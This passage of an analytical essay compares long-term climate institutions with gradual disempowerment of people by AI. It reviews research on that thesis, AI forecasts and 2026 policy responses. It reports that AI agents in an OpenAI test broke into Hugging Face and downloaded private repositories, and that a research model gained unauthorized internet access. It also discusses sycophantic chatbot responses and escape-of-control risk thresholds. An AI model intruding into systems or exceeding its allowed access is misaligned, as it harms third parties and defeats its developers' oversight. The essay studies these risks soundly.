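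The judges objected to how the law divided the effort between the present and the future, an objection very close to the fourth of Carney's premises. They did not find that the government had failed in its duty to protect people from climate change itself. Parliament responded within weeks by raising the 2030 target from a 55% cut to a 65% cut and bringing the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

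Germany has kept these targets, but in 2024 it weakened their enforcement. The original law required any ministry whose sector exceeded its yearly limit to produce an emergency programme. The transport ministry repeatedly faced this requirement before the government replaced it with a looser test of total emissions over several years. Unlike a distant target, which requires little of ministers, a yearly limit can force them to act while they are in office.

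### Guardians for future generations

Hale's "shadow interests" influence politics only if someone speaks for them, and a few countries have given an official that job. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, led by a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could examine bills in most areas other than defence and foreign affairs and ask for time to prepare an opinion. Near the end of a session, a delay could prevent a bill from passing, so legislators had reason to negotiate with him. Many of them came to resent the interference and the cost. When his term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, and it later abolished the commission.

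Hungary elected its first ombudsman for future generations, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He could investigate complaints and take part in court cases. Two years later, Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in parliament and used it to write a new constitution, which took effect in 2012 and merged the separate ombudsmen into one office. The advocate for future generations became a deputy in that office, with fewer powers of his own.

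Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to set long-term objectives and explain how they are pursuing them. A commissioner can advise these bodies, publish recommendations and review their decisions, but can't block them. In 2019, the Welsh government cancelled a motorway around Newport that a planning inspector had supported and the commissioner had opposed. The First Minister cited its cost and environmental damage. The commissioner's objections may have influenced the decision, but a government short of money might have made it anyway. Labour led the Welsh government throughout the Act's first decade, so the Act's survival is weak evidence that it would last under a government that opposed it.

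### The objection from democracy

Binding later governments takes choices away from later voters. If a parliament elected in 2008 can decide what a parliament elected in 2040 must do, people who are now children will live under rules they never voted for, even though they will know things the earlier parliament did not, such as what clean energy costs. A new government may have won its election by promising to cancel its predecessor's plans, and a rule that stops it from doing so will protect mistakes as well as good policies.

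The usual reply is that inaction binds later voters too. In the earlier example of a carbon budget, a world that waits twenty years has to cut emissions five times as fast, and voters at that point can no longer choose the slower cuts. The German court made the same argument in legal terms. Inaction is also harder to reverse than a climate law. A later parliament can repeal the law in a few weeks, whereas some of the carbon dioxide emitted during the delay will remain in the atmosphere for thousands of years.

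This reply refutes the claim that doing nothing leaves the future free, but it doesn't show that any particular target is right. An earlier generation can also waste money on the wrong technology, and its successors can't get that back either. The strength of the objection depends on what the device forbids. The British and Welsh laws mainly require a government to publish its plans, and a majority can repeal these laws, so they constrain later voters very little. A constitutional rule that takes a two-thirds majority of legislators to change constrains them much more. Judges who enforce such a rule also have to decide how to divide a carbon budget between decades, and reasonable people disagree about that.

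Contracts such as Canada's are also open to the objection that they are undemocratic, because a later government can drop the policy but has to pay for doing so, even if its voters never wanted the contracts. Governments also bind their successors this way when they borrow money, and few people regard government bonds as undemocratic. The cap on Canada's liability limits the burden on later taxpayers, but it also weakens the promise.

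### What goes with survival

The six attempts to bind later decision-makers differ in how much power they have and in how easily opponents can remove them:

| Device | Power | What it takes to undo it | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent central banks | Set interest rates | A new law in Britain, a new treaty in the euro area | Survived |
| UK Climate Change Act | Legal limits that courts can enforce | A simple majority | Survived, but the Conservatives promise repeal |
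| German climate ruling | Courts can strike down laws | Two thirds of both houses | Targets survived, yearly sector limits did not |
| Welsh future generations law | Advice and public reporting | A simple majority | Survived |
| Israeli commission | Could delay bills | Leaving the post empty | Ended after one term |
| Hungarian ombudsman | Investigations and court cases | Two thirds of parliament | Demoted |

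High legal barriers seem to help long-term measures last, though they did not in Hungary, where one party could overcome them alone. It may matter more whether undoing a measure requires the consent of people who disagree with each other. Changing the euro area's treaty requires the agreement of every member state, and changing Canada's pension plan, which has kept its reserve since the 1990s, requires the agreement of most provinces.

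Long-term policies are also easier to defend when ending them would soon hurt someone. Savers and lenders would suffer quickly if a central bank lost its independence, and a company with a carbon contract could demand payment. The Israeli commission protected people who did not yet exist, so nobody alive lost much when it closed. Visible costs, by contrast, create opponents. Canada ended its charge on motorists but kept a weaker form of its charge on factories, even though companies probably pass some of that cost on to their customers.

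Survival is a poor measure of success, however, because an institution may last by having little power. Legislators removed the Israeli commissioner, who could obstruct them, while the Welsh commissioner, who can only advise, is still in place. The central banks' climate network grew after losing its American members, perhaps because it requires so little of those that remain. Independent central banks are the clearest case of a device that has kept its power and survived, but they deal with inflation, which voters notice within months.

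Six cases are too few to show which of these features matters. If a coin toss decided whether each device had a given feature, the chance that the feature would match success or failure in all six cases, in one direction or the other, would be 2 in 64. A researcher who considered twenty such features would have an almost even chance of finding at least one that matched by luck. The real features also occur together. Hungary's ombudsman lost a powerful office under a government that was weakening other checks on its power at the same time, so the case is weak evidence about guardians for future generations in particular. Writers on the subject also choose famous cases, which tend to be the ones that failed dramatically or lasted a long time.

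A clearer test would follow one device as its political support changes while its legal design stays the same. The UK Climate Change Act is becoming such a case. Both large parties supported it for its first 17 years, and the next general election, due by August 2029, may show whether it can survive without the support of one of them.

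## Gradual AI disempowerment as a slow harm

Long-term policies tend to survive when dropping them would soon hurt people who can retaliate, such as lenders or voters. Gradual disempowerment by AI could leave most people unable to retaliate. Later writers mostly discuss the version of this thesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

### Why institutions serve people

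According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments and markets do roughly what people want partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army, and they think this need may matter more than voting does. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Cafés serve people because people can pay, and people can pay mainly because employers need their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex jobs. If AI can do the complex jobs too, wages will dwindle, and companies will have less reason to make what people want.

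The argument for culture is similar. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it usually declined with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human communities. A government also relies on police officers and soldiers who may refuse an order, and on officials who use their own judgement when applying the law, but AI systems could replace many of these people.

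Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting it. A company that has people check every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a government that avoids AI may fall behind other countries. Even a company that planned for the year 2100 would have to match its competitors' prices next year. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a commons problem as well as a problem of short time horizons.

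Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence among the economy, the state and public opinion can run in any direction, so a healthy state may not restrain the economy, and public opinion may not restrain the state. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway both governments and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same. If they succeeded, they would have more profits to spend on lobbying.

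In the more extreme outcome the paper describes, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities, which would be hard to miss. In the milder one, people may be richer than today, with less crime and better public services, but have less and less say in what happens. In a simplified model in the paper, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do every task. A labour ministry that relied on wage figures would see encouraging data until the collapse began.

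### From wages to political leverage

When employers replace workers with AI, less of the national income goes to wages and more to the owners of AI systems. The government then collects less tax from workers and more from AI profits, so it has less need for a healthy, educated and co-operative population and loses less by ignoring what citizens want.

Suppose a government raises 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what workers spend. A general strike that stops a fifth of all work would cost it 14% of its revenue. If the share from those taxes falls by 2 percentage points a year, the same strike would cost it 10% after ten years and 4% after twenty-five. The loss that strikers can threaten shrinks by only 0.4 percentage points a year, so workers have no obvious reason to strike over the decline in any single year.

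As historical support for this chain, Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers drove them to build more responsive institutions. As a contrasting case, they cite "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income, so their governments can do without most people's taxes and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

Sharing the profits from AI would protect people's incomes but might not protect their leverage. If most citizens lived on state payments, the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state, which is under similar pressure.

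The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a government becomes less responsive to its citizens when it needs less of their tax money. Most retired people do not work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions, because retired people vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that voting rights and courts can keep a government responsive even when it doesn't need much of its citizens' money. But both depend partly on people the state does need, such as the officials who count the votes and the police who would have to enforce an illegal order. No country has yet tested whether elections still constrain a government that can do without nearly everyone's work.

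### How it differs from climate change

The comparison with climate change is helpful mainly where it fails.

| | Climate change | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of measurement | Tonnes of carbon dioxide, degrees of warming | No agreed unit |
| Who gains from each step | People who use fossil fuels and companies that sell them | People, companies and governments that use AI, and companies that sell it |
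| Who suffers | Mostly later generations | Workers first, then perhaps almost everyone |
| Reversibility | Very slow, for physical reasons | Possible while people keep the means to reverse it |
| Effect on the capacity to respond | Mostly indirect | Direct, since lost influence is the harm |

Without a unit for measuring disempowerment, nobody can set the equivalent of a carbon budget, or record a baseline and keep it fixed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, AI's share as a separate category, and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. Each of these measures can mislead. Labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and a manager who signs whatever the software recommends would still count as a human decision-maker.

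A household that switches from coal power to wind power still has electricity. It is harder to think of a substitute that would give a company the savings from AI and leave its workers with the same bargaining power, because much of the saving comes from no longer needing those workers. However, many of the people harmed by AI disempowerment would be alive to object. Workers who lose their jobs can vote at the next election, unlike people born in 2080, who have no vote on today's emissions.

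Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years regardless of policy, whereas a parliament could in principle take a decision back from an AI system tomorrow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if people also lose the means of restoring their influence, such as the right to overrule a system, an alternative to it, and institutions able to change the arrangement. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, in which changing course becomes expensive, but here people may also lose the authority to do so.

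The effect on the capacity to respond sets gradual disempowerment apart most clearly. A drought may strain a government's budget, but it doesn't take away the farmers' votes. Suppose the political pressure for a reform is

pressure = concern × leverage

where both run from 0 to 1 and concern grows in step with the harm. With climate change, leverage stays at 1, so pressure grows as the damage does. If a reform needs a pressure of 0.3, it will pass once the harm reaches 0.3. With disempowerment, each bit of harm is a bit of lost leverage. When people have lost 30% of their influence, pressure is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. It peaks at 0.25 when they have lost half and then declines, so the reform never passes, even though concern keeps growing.

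An easier reform that needs a pressure of 0.2 could pass only while the loss is between about 28% and 72%. If people lose influence at a steady rate over 25 years, reformers could pass it only from about year 7 to year 18. The example exaggerates the contrast, since oil companies also use their profits to resist climate policy. It also assumes that people become concerned only about influence they have already lost. If a credible forecast alarmed them in year 1, they could act while they still had nearly all their influence.

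### Sahoo's model of policy myopia

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that policy myopia, the tendency to put visible crises ahead of invisible structural risks, is the primary mechanism of disempowerment after AGI arrives. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

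He describes three linked processes. In "salience capture", AI systems that rank information by how much attention it attracts push sudden, emotional events ahead of slow problems, and institutions spend their money accordingly. In the "capacity cascade", repeated crises use up the funds and analysts that prevention needs. Experts leave, the institution hands more decisions to AI, and the remaining staff get out of practice. In "value lock-in", the AI systems keep pursuing the values their designers gave them after people's values have changed, because nobody is left with the skill and standing to revise them. An institution stuck with old values is then less able to resist the next wave of outrage.

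Sahoo turns the loss of capacity into an equation. In a year when people do not use their capacity to question AI decisions,

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − δ × D − α)

where D is the share of decisions the institution delegates to AI, δ is the yearly loss from delegation and α is the yearly loss from disuse. He sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. An institution that delegates everything therefore loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year and has about 6% left after 15 years. Below some threshold, he argues, rebuilding costs more than institutions will ever choose to spend.

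In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach that threshold in 15–20 years, or in 25–35 years with standard safeguards such as public registers where people can challenge AI decisions. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different figures, about 18 years without the safeguards and 25 with them. These times follow from the numbers Sahoo chose, and nobody has observed an institution go through this process. With lower rates of loss he gets 40–50 years, and with higher rates 8–12. The time also depends on where the threshold is set. At full delegation with his main settings, capacity falls below 20% of its original level after about 9 years and below 5% after about 16.

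In Sahoo's simulation, capacity can only shrink, because the equation has no term for hiring, training or anything else that could raise it. Changing the rates changes only how fast it shrinks. Sahoo takes some confidence from every version reaching the same outcome, but this doesn't show whether institutions would rebuild their expertise once they noticed the loss, which matters for whether the loss is reversible.

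The evidence for the rates is also poor. Sahoo supports a loss of 8% a year with a figure for British prison privatisation from a 1989 book, published three years before the country's first privately run prison opened. He cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* for the claim that unused skills decay by 10–20% a month.

He also tests the capacity cascade against the US federal budget. By his classification, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. He says this was a drop from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The percentages appear to be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even if the fall is real, AI had little to do with the federal budget for most of the period, so the fall would be another example of governments neglecting prevention, like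 the disaster budgets Healy and Malhotra studied.

Myopia could still speed up disempowerment. An agency that spends every year on emergencies may well hand its routine decisions to software and lose the staff who could check them. Sahoo's proposed warning signs, such as how often officials challenge an AI recommendation and how long experts in prevention stay in their jobs, could also help with the missing unit of measurement. But he does not show that myopia is the main cause. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes far-sighted companies and governments to delegate too, so longer horizons would leave much of the problem unsolved.

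### The case for expecting resistance

In accounts of gradual disempowerment, people tend to put up little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and objects that both include only feedback that makes things worse. Both contain little about conflict or about people organising to stop a change they dislike.

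Jedlička's historical examples include English textile workers, who smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers, who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. The workers AI threatens now are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also cites reactance theory from psychology, which predicts that people who feel a freedom is under threat will try to get it back. He expects some people to grow attached to AI systems, or to depend on them for a living, and to defend the systems against those who have lost out.

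He also thinks the process is unlikely to be uniform across the world. The European Union's employment protection and social security might soften the effects, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as global and permanent, which is hard to reconcile with such differences. They could answer that economic and military competition will push slower countries to keep up, but that is a prediction about governments' choices, and governments have sometimes agreed to limit weapons they could have built.

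Jedlička's main proposal is the "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect extremely powerful AI, whether or not it ever arrives. He compares such expectations to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A forecast of disempowerment might have the opposite effect, alarming enough people that they prevent it.

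Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and co-ordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily", because companies would use their growing wealth to influence both government and public opinion. They also think a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it became a threat. Jedlička finds this treatment of conflict too brief, and he has a point, because the security forces it describes belong to a late stage of the process and don't explain why people would stay passive earlier.

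His argument shows that resistance is likely, not that it would succeed. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that suppressing a revolt may strengthen a government, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. He offers no probabilities. The disagreement is largely about timing, because workers can win a great deal by striking while employers still need them, but the same strike twenty years later might cause no disruption.

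### Evidence from AI conversations

Researchers have begun to measure how AI affects its users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, using an automated tool designed to protect privacy. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They looked for conversations that could disempower a user in any of three ways. Their example is a user deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The assistant might leave her with the false belief that the forest is degraded scrubland, press her into a value judgement that isn't really hers, or write a public comment for her that misrepresents what she thinks.

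Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or at most about 1,500 in the sample. The risk was higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and seemed to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

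In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, but the people who gave feedback in 2025 may have differed from earlier raters. Users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits the worry that each step towards dependence can feel like a benefit at the time.

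None of this measures a society-wide loss of influence. Sharma and colleagues mostly rated a conversation's potential to disempower someone, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next. They studied one company's product and did not compare it with advice from other sources, such as friends or newspapers. More importantly, a society could become disempowered even if every conversation were healthy. If a bank replaced its loan officers with an accurate and honest AI system, customers would not be misled, but the loan officers would lose their wages and bargaining power.

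The opposite is also possible, since many people could take bad advice from chatbots while employers and governments needed them as much as ever. The researchers describe the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured. They suggest a link between the two, though it is still a hypothesis. Teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone, and if the assistants distort what those people value, more of the economy's work will reflect the distortion.

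### How slow is it?

"Gradual" here means that people would lose influence in many small steps, over an unspecified length of time. How long it would take depends partly on how soon AI can do most people's work, and forecasters' estimates of that differ by more than twenty years.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar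 work would arrive before 2028. The forecasts for 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI in a survey in April and May 2026. The institute's demanding definition required AGI to outperform professionals in the top tenth of their field across non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

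The panel answered before the evidence that most influenced the November forecast came out. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that help from AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of AI causing that much acceleration by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

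Outsiders can't check much of the report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, calling it proprietary. The blogger Zvi finds the conclusion convincing, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at publicly released models could still argue that the pace has hardly changed.

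METR measured progress by scores on well-defined tests, and real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the popular forecasts imply. He says that at OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

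Past forecasts of AI progress have been both too fast and too slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in 2025, was too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original forecasting method had "huge weaknesses". But *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. These results are a reason to give the 2050 date less weight, but they don't show that 2027 is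 right.

Capable AI would also take time to spread. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in under three years, and a 50% chance that this will take under ten. Personal computers took about twenty years to reach most of the jobs where they were useful. If capable AI arrives at the end of 2027 and spreads in three years, it will be doing half of all knowledge work around the start of 2031. If it arrives in 2050 and takes ten years to spread, it will reach that point in 2060. People might lose political influence even more slowly, because they would keep their votes after losing their jobs.

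On the slow view, gradual disempowerment has the same horizon problem as climate change, but on the fast view, much of it could happen within one or two electoral terms. The US president elected in 2028 will still be in office at the start of 2031. Discounting matters much less over so short a period. At a discount rate of 10%, a loss of 100 is worth about 75 today if it is three years away and about 10 if it is 24 years away. A politician with an ordinary time horizon would have good reason to care, and sudden mass redundancies would attract attention that a slow decline would not.

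Lawmaking might then be too slow. Canada took more than two years to pass a law in response to its actuary's pension warning, and Britain took seven to make Carney's proposal for climate disclosure a legal requirement. The forecasts can change faster than that. In August 2026, Kokotajlo still thought there was a 50% chance that AI able to replace human researchers would arrive before 2029, and by November he expected it in 2027. In the earlier example of political pressure, there would be about 11 years in which the easier reform could pass if influence disappeared gradually over 25 years, but just over two if it disappeared over five.

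## What has moved institutions to act on AI

Lawmakers may have only a few years to respond to gradual disempowerment, so it matters whether they need a disaster to prompt them. The year 2026 offers a rough test. Before a sudden, well-publicised AI incident in July, legislators had already written some laws about harms that had not yet occurred.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July. It later called the intrusion a "warning shot", according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Although the known losses were modest, the intrusion was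 a good example of a focusing event because it was sudden, had few precedents and suggested that worse could follow.

OpenAI responded by slowing its own development, even though it was racing other companies. By 18 August it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026)). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that a quarter of its product engineers had switched to working only on safety (Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026)). In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited, unauthorized internet access. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

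The pauses show that companies will sometimes make immediate sacrifices that no law requires. But OpenAI could end the September pause because it had particular weaknesses to find and repair. Even then, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said they had not verified the fixes for several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If people lose influence because thousands of employers each automate a few tasks, no company has a comparable fault to repair or a clear point at which to end a pause.

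Official inquiries came a little later. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened one with a letter to Altman on 9 September (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described separate demands for information from senators of both parties. Hawley also chaired a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. At the hearing, Hawley asked why the law should not simply make AI companies pay for the damage their systems cause (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, asking a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging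 Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

Liability works best when a victim can identify a loss and who caused it. Hugging Face could do both, but a worker whose bargaining power shrinks a little each year would not know whom to sue. Bonta goes somewhat beyond compensation by arguing that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, a continuing danger to everyone, but the danger he describes is still one of sudden attacks. He also called the intrusion one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

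The intrusion did not lead to stricter federal rules either. In June, a month earlier, President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release, apparently because of cybersecurity risks. In September he endorsed corporate "self-policing", which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a move in the other direction. In early December, members of Congress were circulating several bills but disagreed on what a law should contain, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

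### Laws about harms that have not happened

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, more than three months before the intrusion (Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026)). A similar law in California had been in force since January. New York's law and an Illinois law both take effect at the start of 2027, and the Illinois law adds independent audits of whether companies comply, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. All three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

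The RAISE Act covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing severe risks and review it every year. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. In November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

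The New York and California laws show that institutions can act without an event to prompt them. They are weaker evidence that politicians will impose large costs for the sake of the future. The direct costs of New York's RAISE Act fall on a few companies instead of on voters, and the law mostly requires those companies to plan and report. Its maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue, and for larger companies the share is smaller.

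New York's legislators acted without waiting for a disaster, but their law defines catastrophic risk in terms of single, large incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), there must be a risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do so in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. If an AI system caused $100 million of property damage in each of 20 unrelated incidents, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold. Lost wages and lost political influence would not count towards it, because they are not property damage.

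The GAO, Congress's auditor, tested four popular chatbots and found that each gave information within 12 hours that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who had requested the tests, then planned hearings for the new Congress, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI said the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT. Hassan acted on a warning rather than waiting for deaths, but the harm she wants to prevent would be sudden and have identifiable victims.

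AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay with a similar title in September. Both addressed future harm, but they are poor tests of whether people act without an event, because the letter came out in the same month as the intrusion and the essay two months later. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and co-operating internationally. Slower development would give workers and voters more time to respond while employers still need them, but it would not by itself preserve anyone's bargaining power. A society could still hand over the same decisions ten years later.

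Of these measures, a separate New York law on chatbots and minors probably comes closest to addressing a slow harm. Hochul signed it in October, and it takes effect in June 2027. It restricts emotionally manipulative and sycophantic responses, which can gradually affect a user over many conversations, much like the reliance that Sharma and colleagues observed. But the law protects children as individual users and does not address what happens to adults' influence when employers and governments stop needing them.

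Legislators seem able to act early when they can picture a harm as an event. But their silence on gradual disempowerment is only weak evidence that the slowness of the harm is the obstacle. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) appeared in 2025, and other researchers still dispute its thesis. Legislators who knew of the thesis and found it unconvincing would also have stayed silent.

### Delay and dilution

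Governments and companies also postponed or weakened several safeguards in 2026. A short time horizon could explain this, but so could competition or a sincere belief that the risk is small. These explanations predict different behaviour when rivals offer to act together.

Suppose an AI company could pause at a cost of 3 and that a disaster would cost it 100. The chance of disaster is 10% if nobody pauses, 9% if this company pauses alone, and 2% if all its rivals pause too. A company that plans far ahead and accepts these odds gains 1 from pausing alone and 8 from a joint pause. Another company might give future losses only 30% of their value, and a third might think the risks are a fifth as large:

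| Company | Gain from pausing alone | Gain from a joint pause | Would join a joint pause costing 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans far ahead and accepts the odds | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| Has a short horizon | 0.3 | 2.4 | No |
| Doubts the risk | 0.2 | 1.6 | No |

A company might refuse to pause alone because of competition, doubt about the risk, or a short time horizon, and an observer can't easily tell which from the refusal. A company held back only by competition would accept a joint pause. Better evidence could persuade a company that doubts the risk, while one with a short horizon would need a larger stake in the future.

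Competition seems to be the best explanation for Anthropic's change of policy in February. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it replaced this pledge with one that depends on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors. A company that neglected the future would not need such a condition. But competition can also be a convenient excuse. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), which gives them another reason to avoid delays now. A verifiable offer of a joint pause would be a better test of Anthropic's motives than the wording of its policy.

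The EU's delay in applying its AI Act is harder to classify. The Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. EU lawmakers postponed most of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. One of the duties is to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and it is among the few existing rules that bear directly on human influence.

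Elections explain little of the EU's delay, because the next European Parliament election is not due until 2029 and most of the lawmakers who voted for the delay will still be in office when the duties apply. A present-biased planner would also postpone a duty just as it came due, but the European Commission had a practical reason. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. Worries about European companies falling behind also played a part. Disagreement about the risk probably mattered less, because lawmakers kept the duties instead of repealing them.

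In the United States, Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board committees review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines are close enough for outsiders to see within weeks whether the companies have met them.

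A joint promise should ease competition between the signatories, because each knows the others have made it too. It does less to reassure them about rivals who did not sign, or about signatories who might quietly do less than they promised. The accord also contains no commitment to slow down.

Trump appears to have mixed motives for preferring a voluntary approach. The Associated Press reported that he regards the AI industry as critical for global competition and as an engine for the stock market. Competition with China would worry even a president who planned decades ahead, and senators at Hawley's hearing disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. Concern for the stock market fits a short horizon better, since share prices can fall on the day a government announces a rule.

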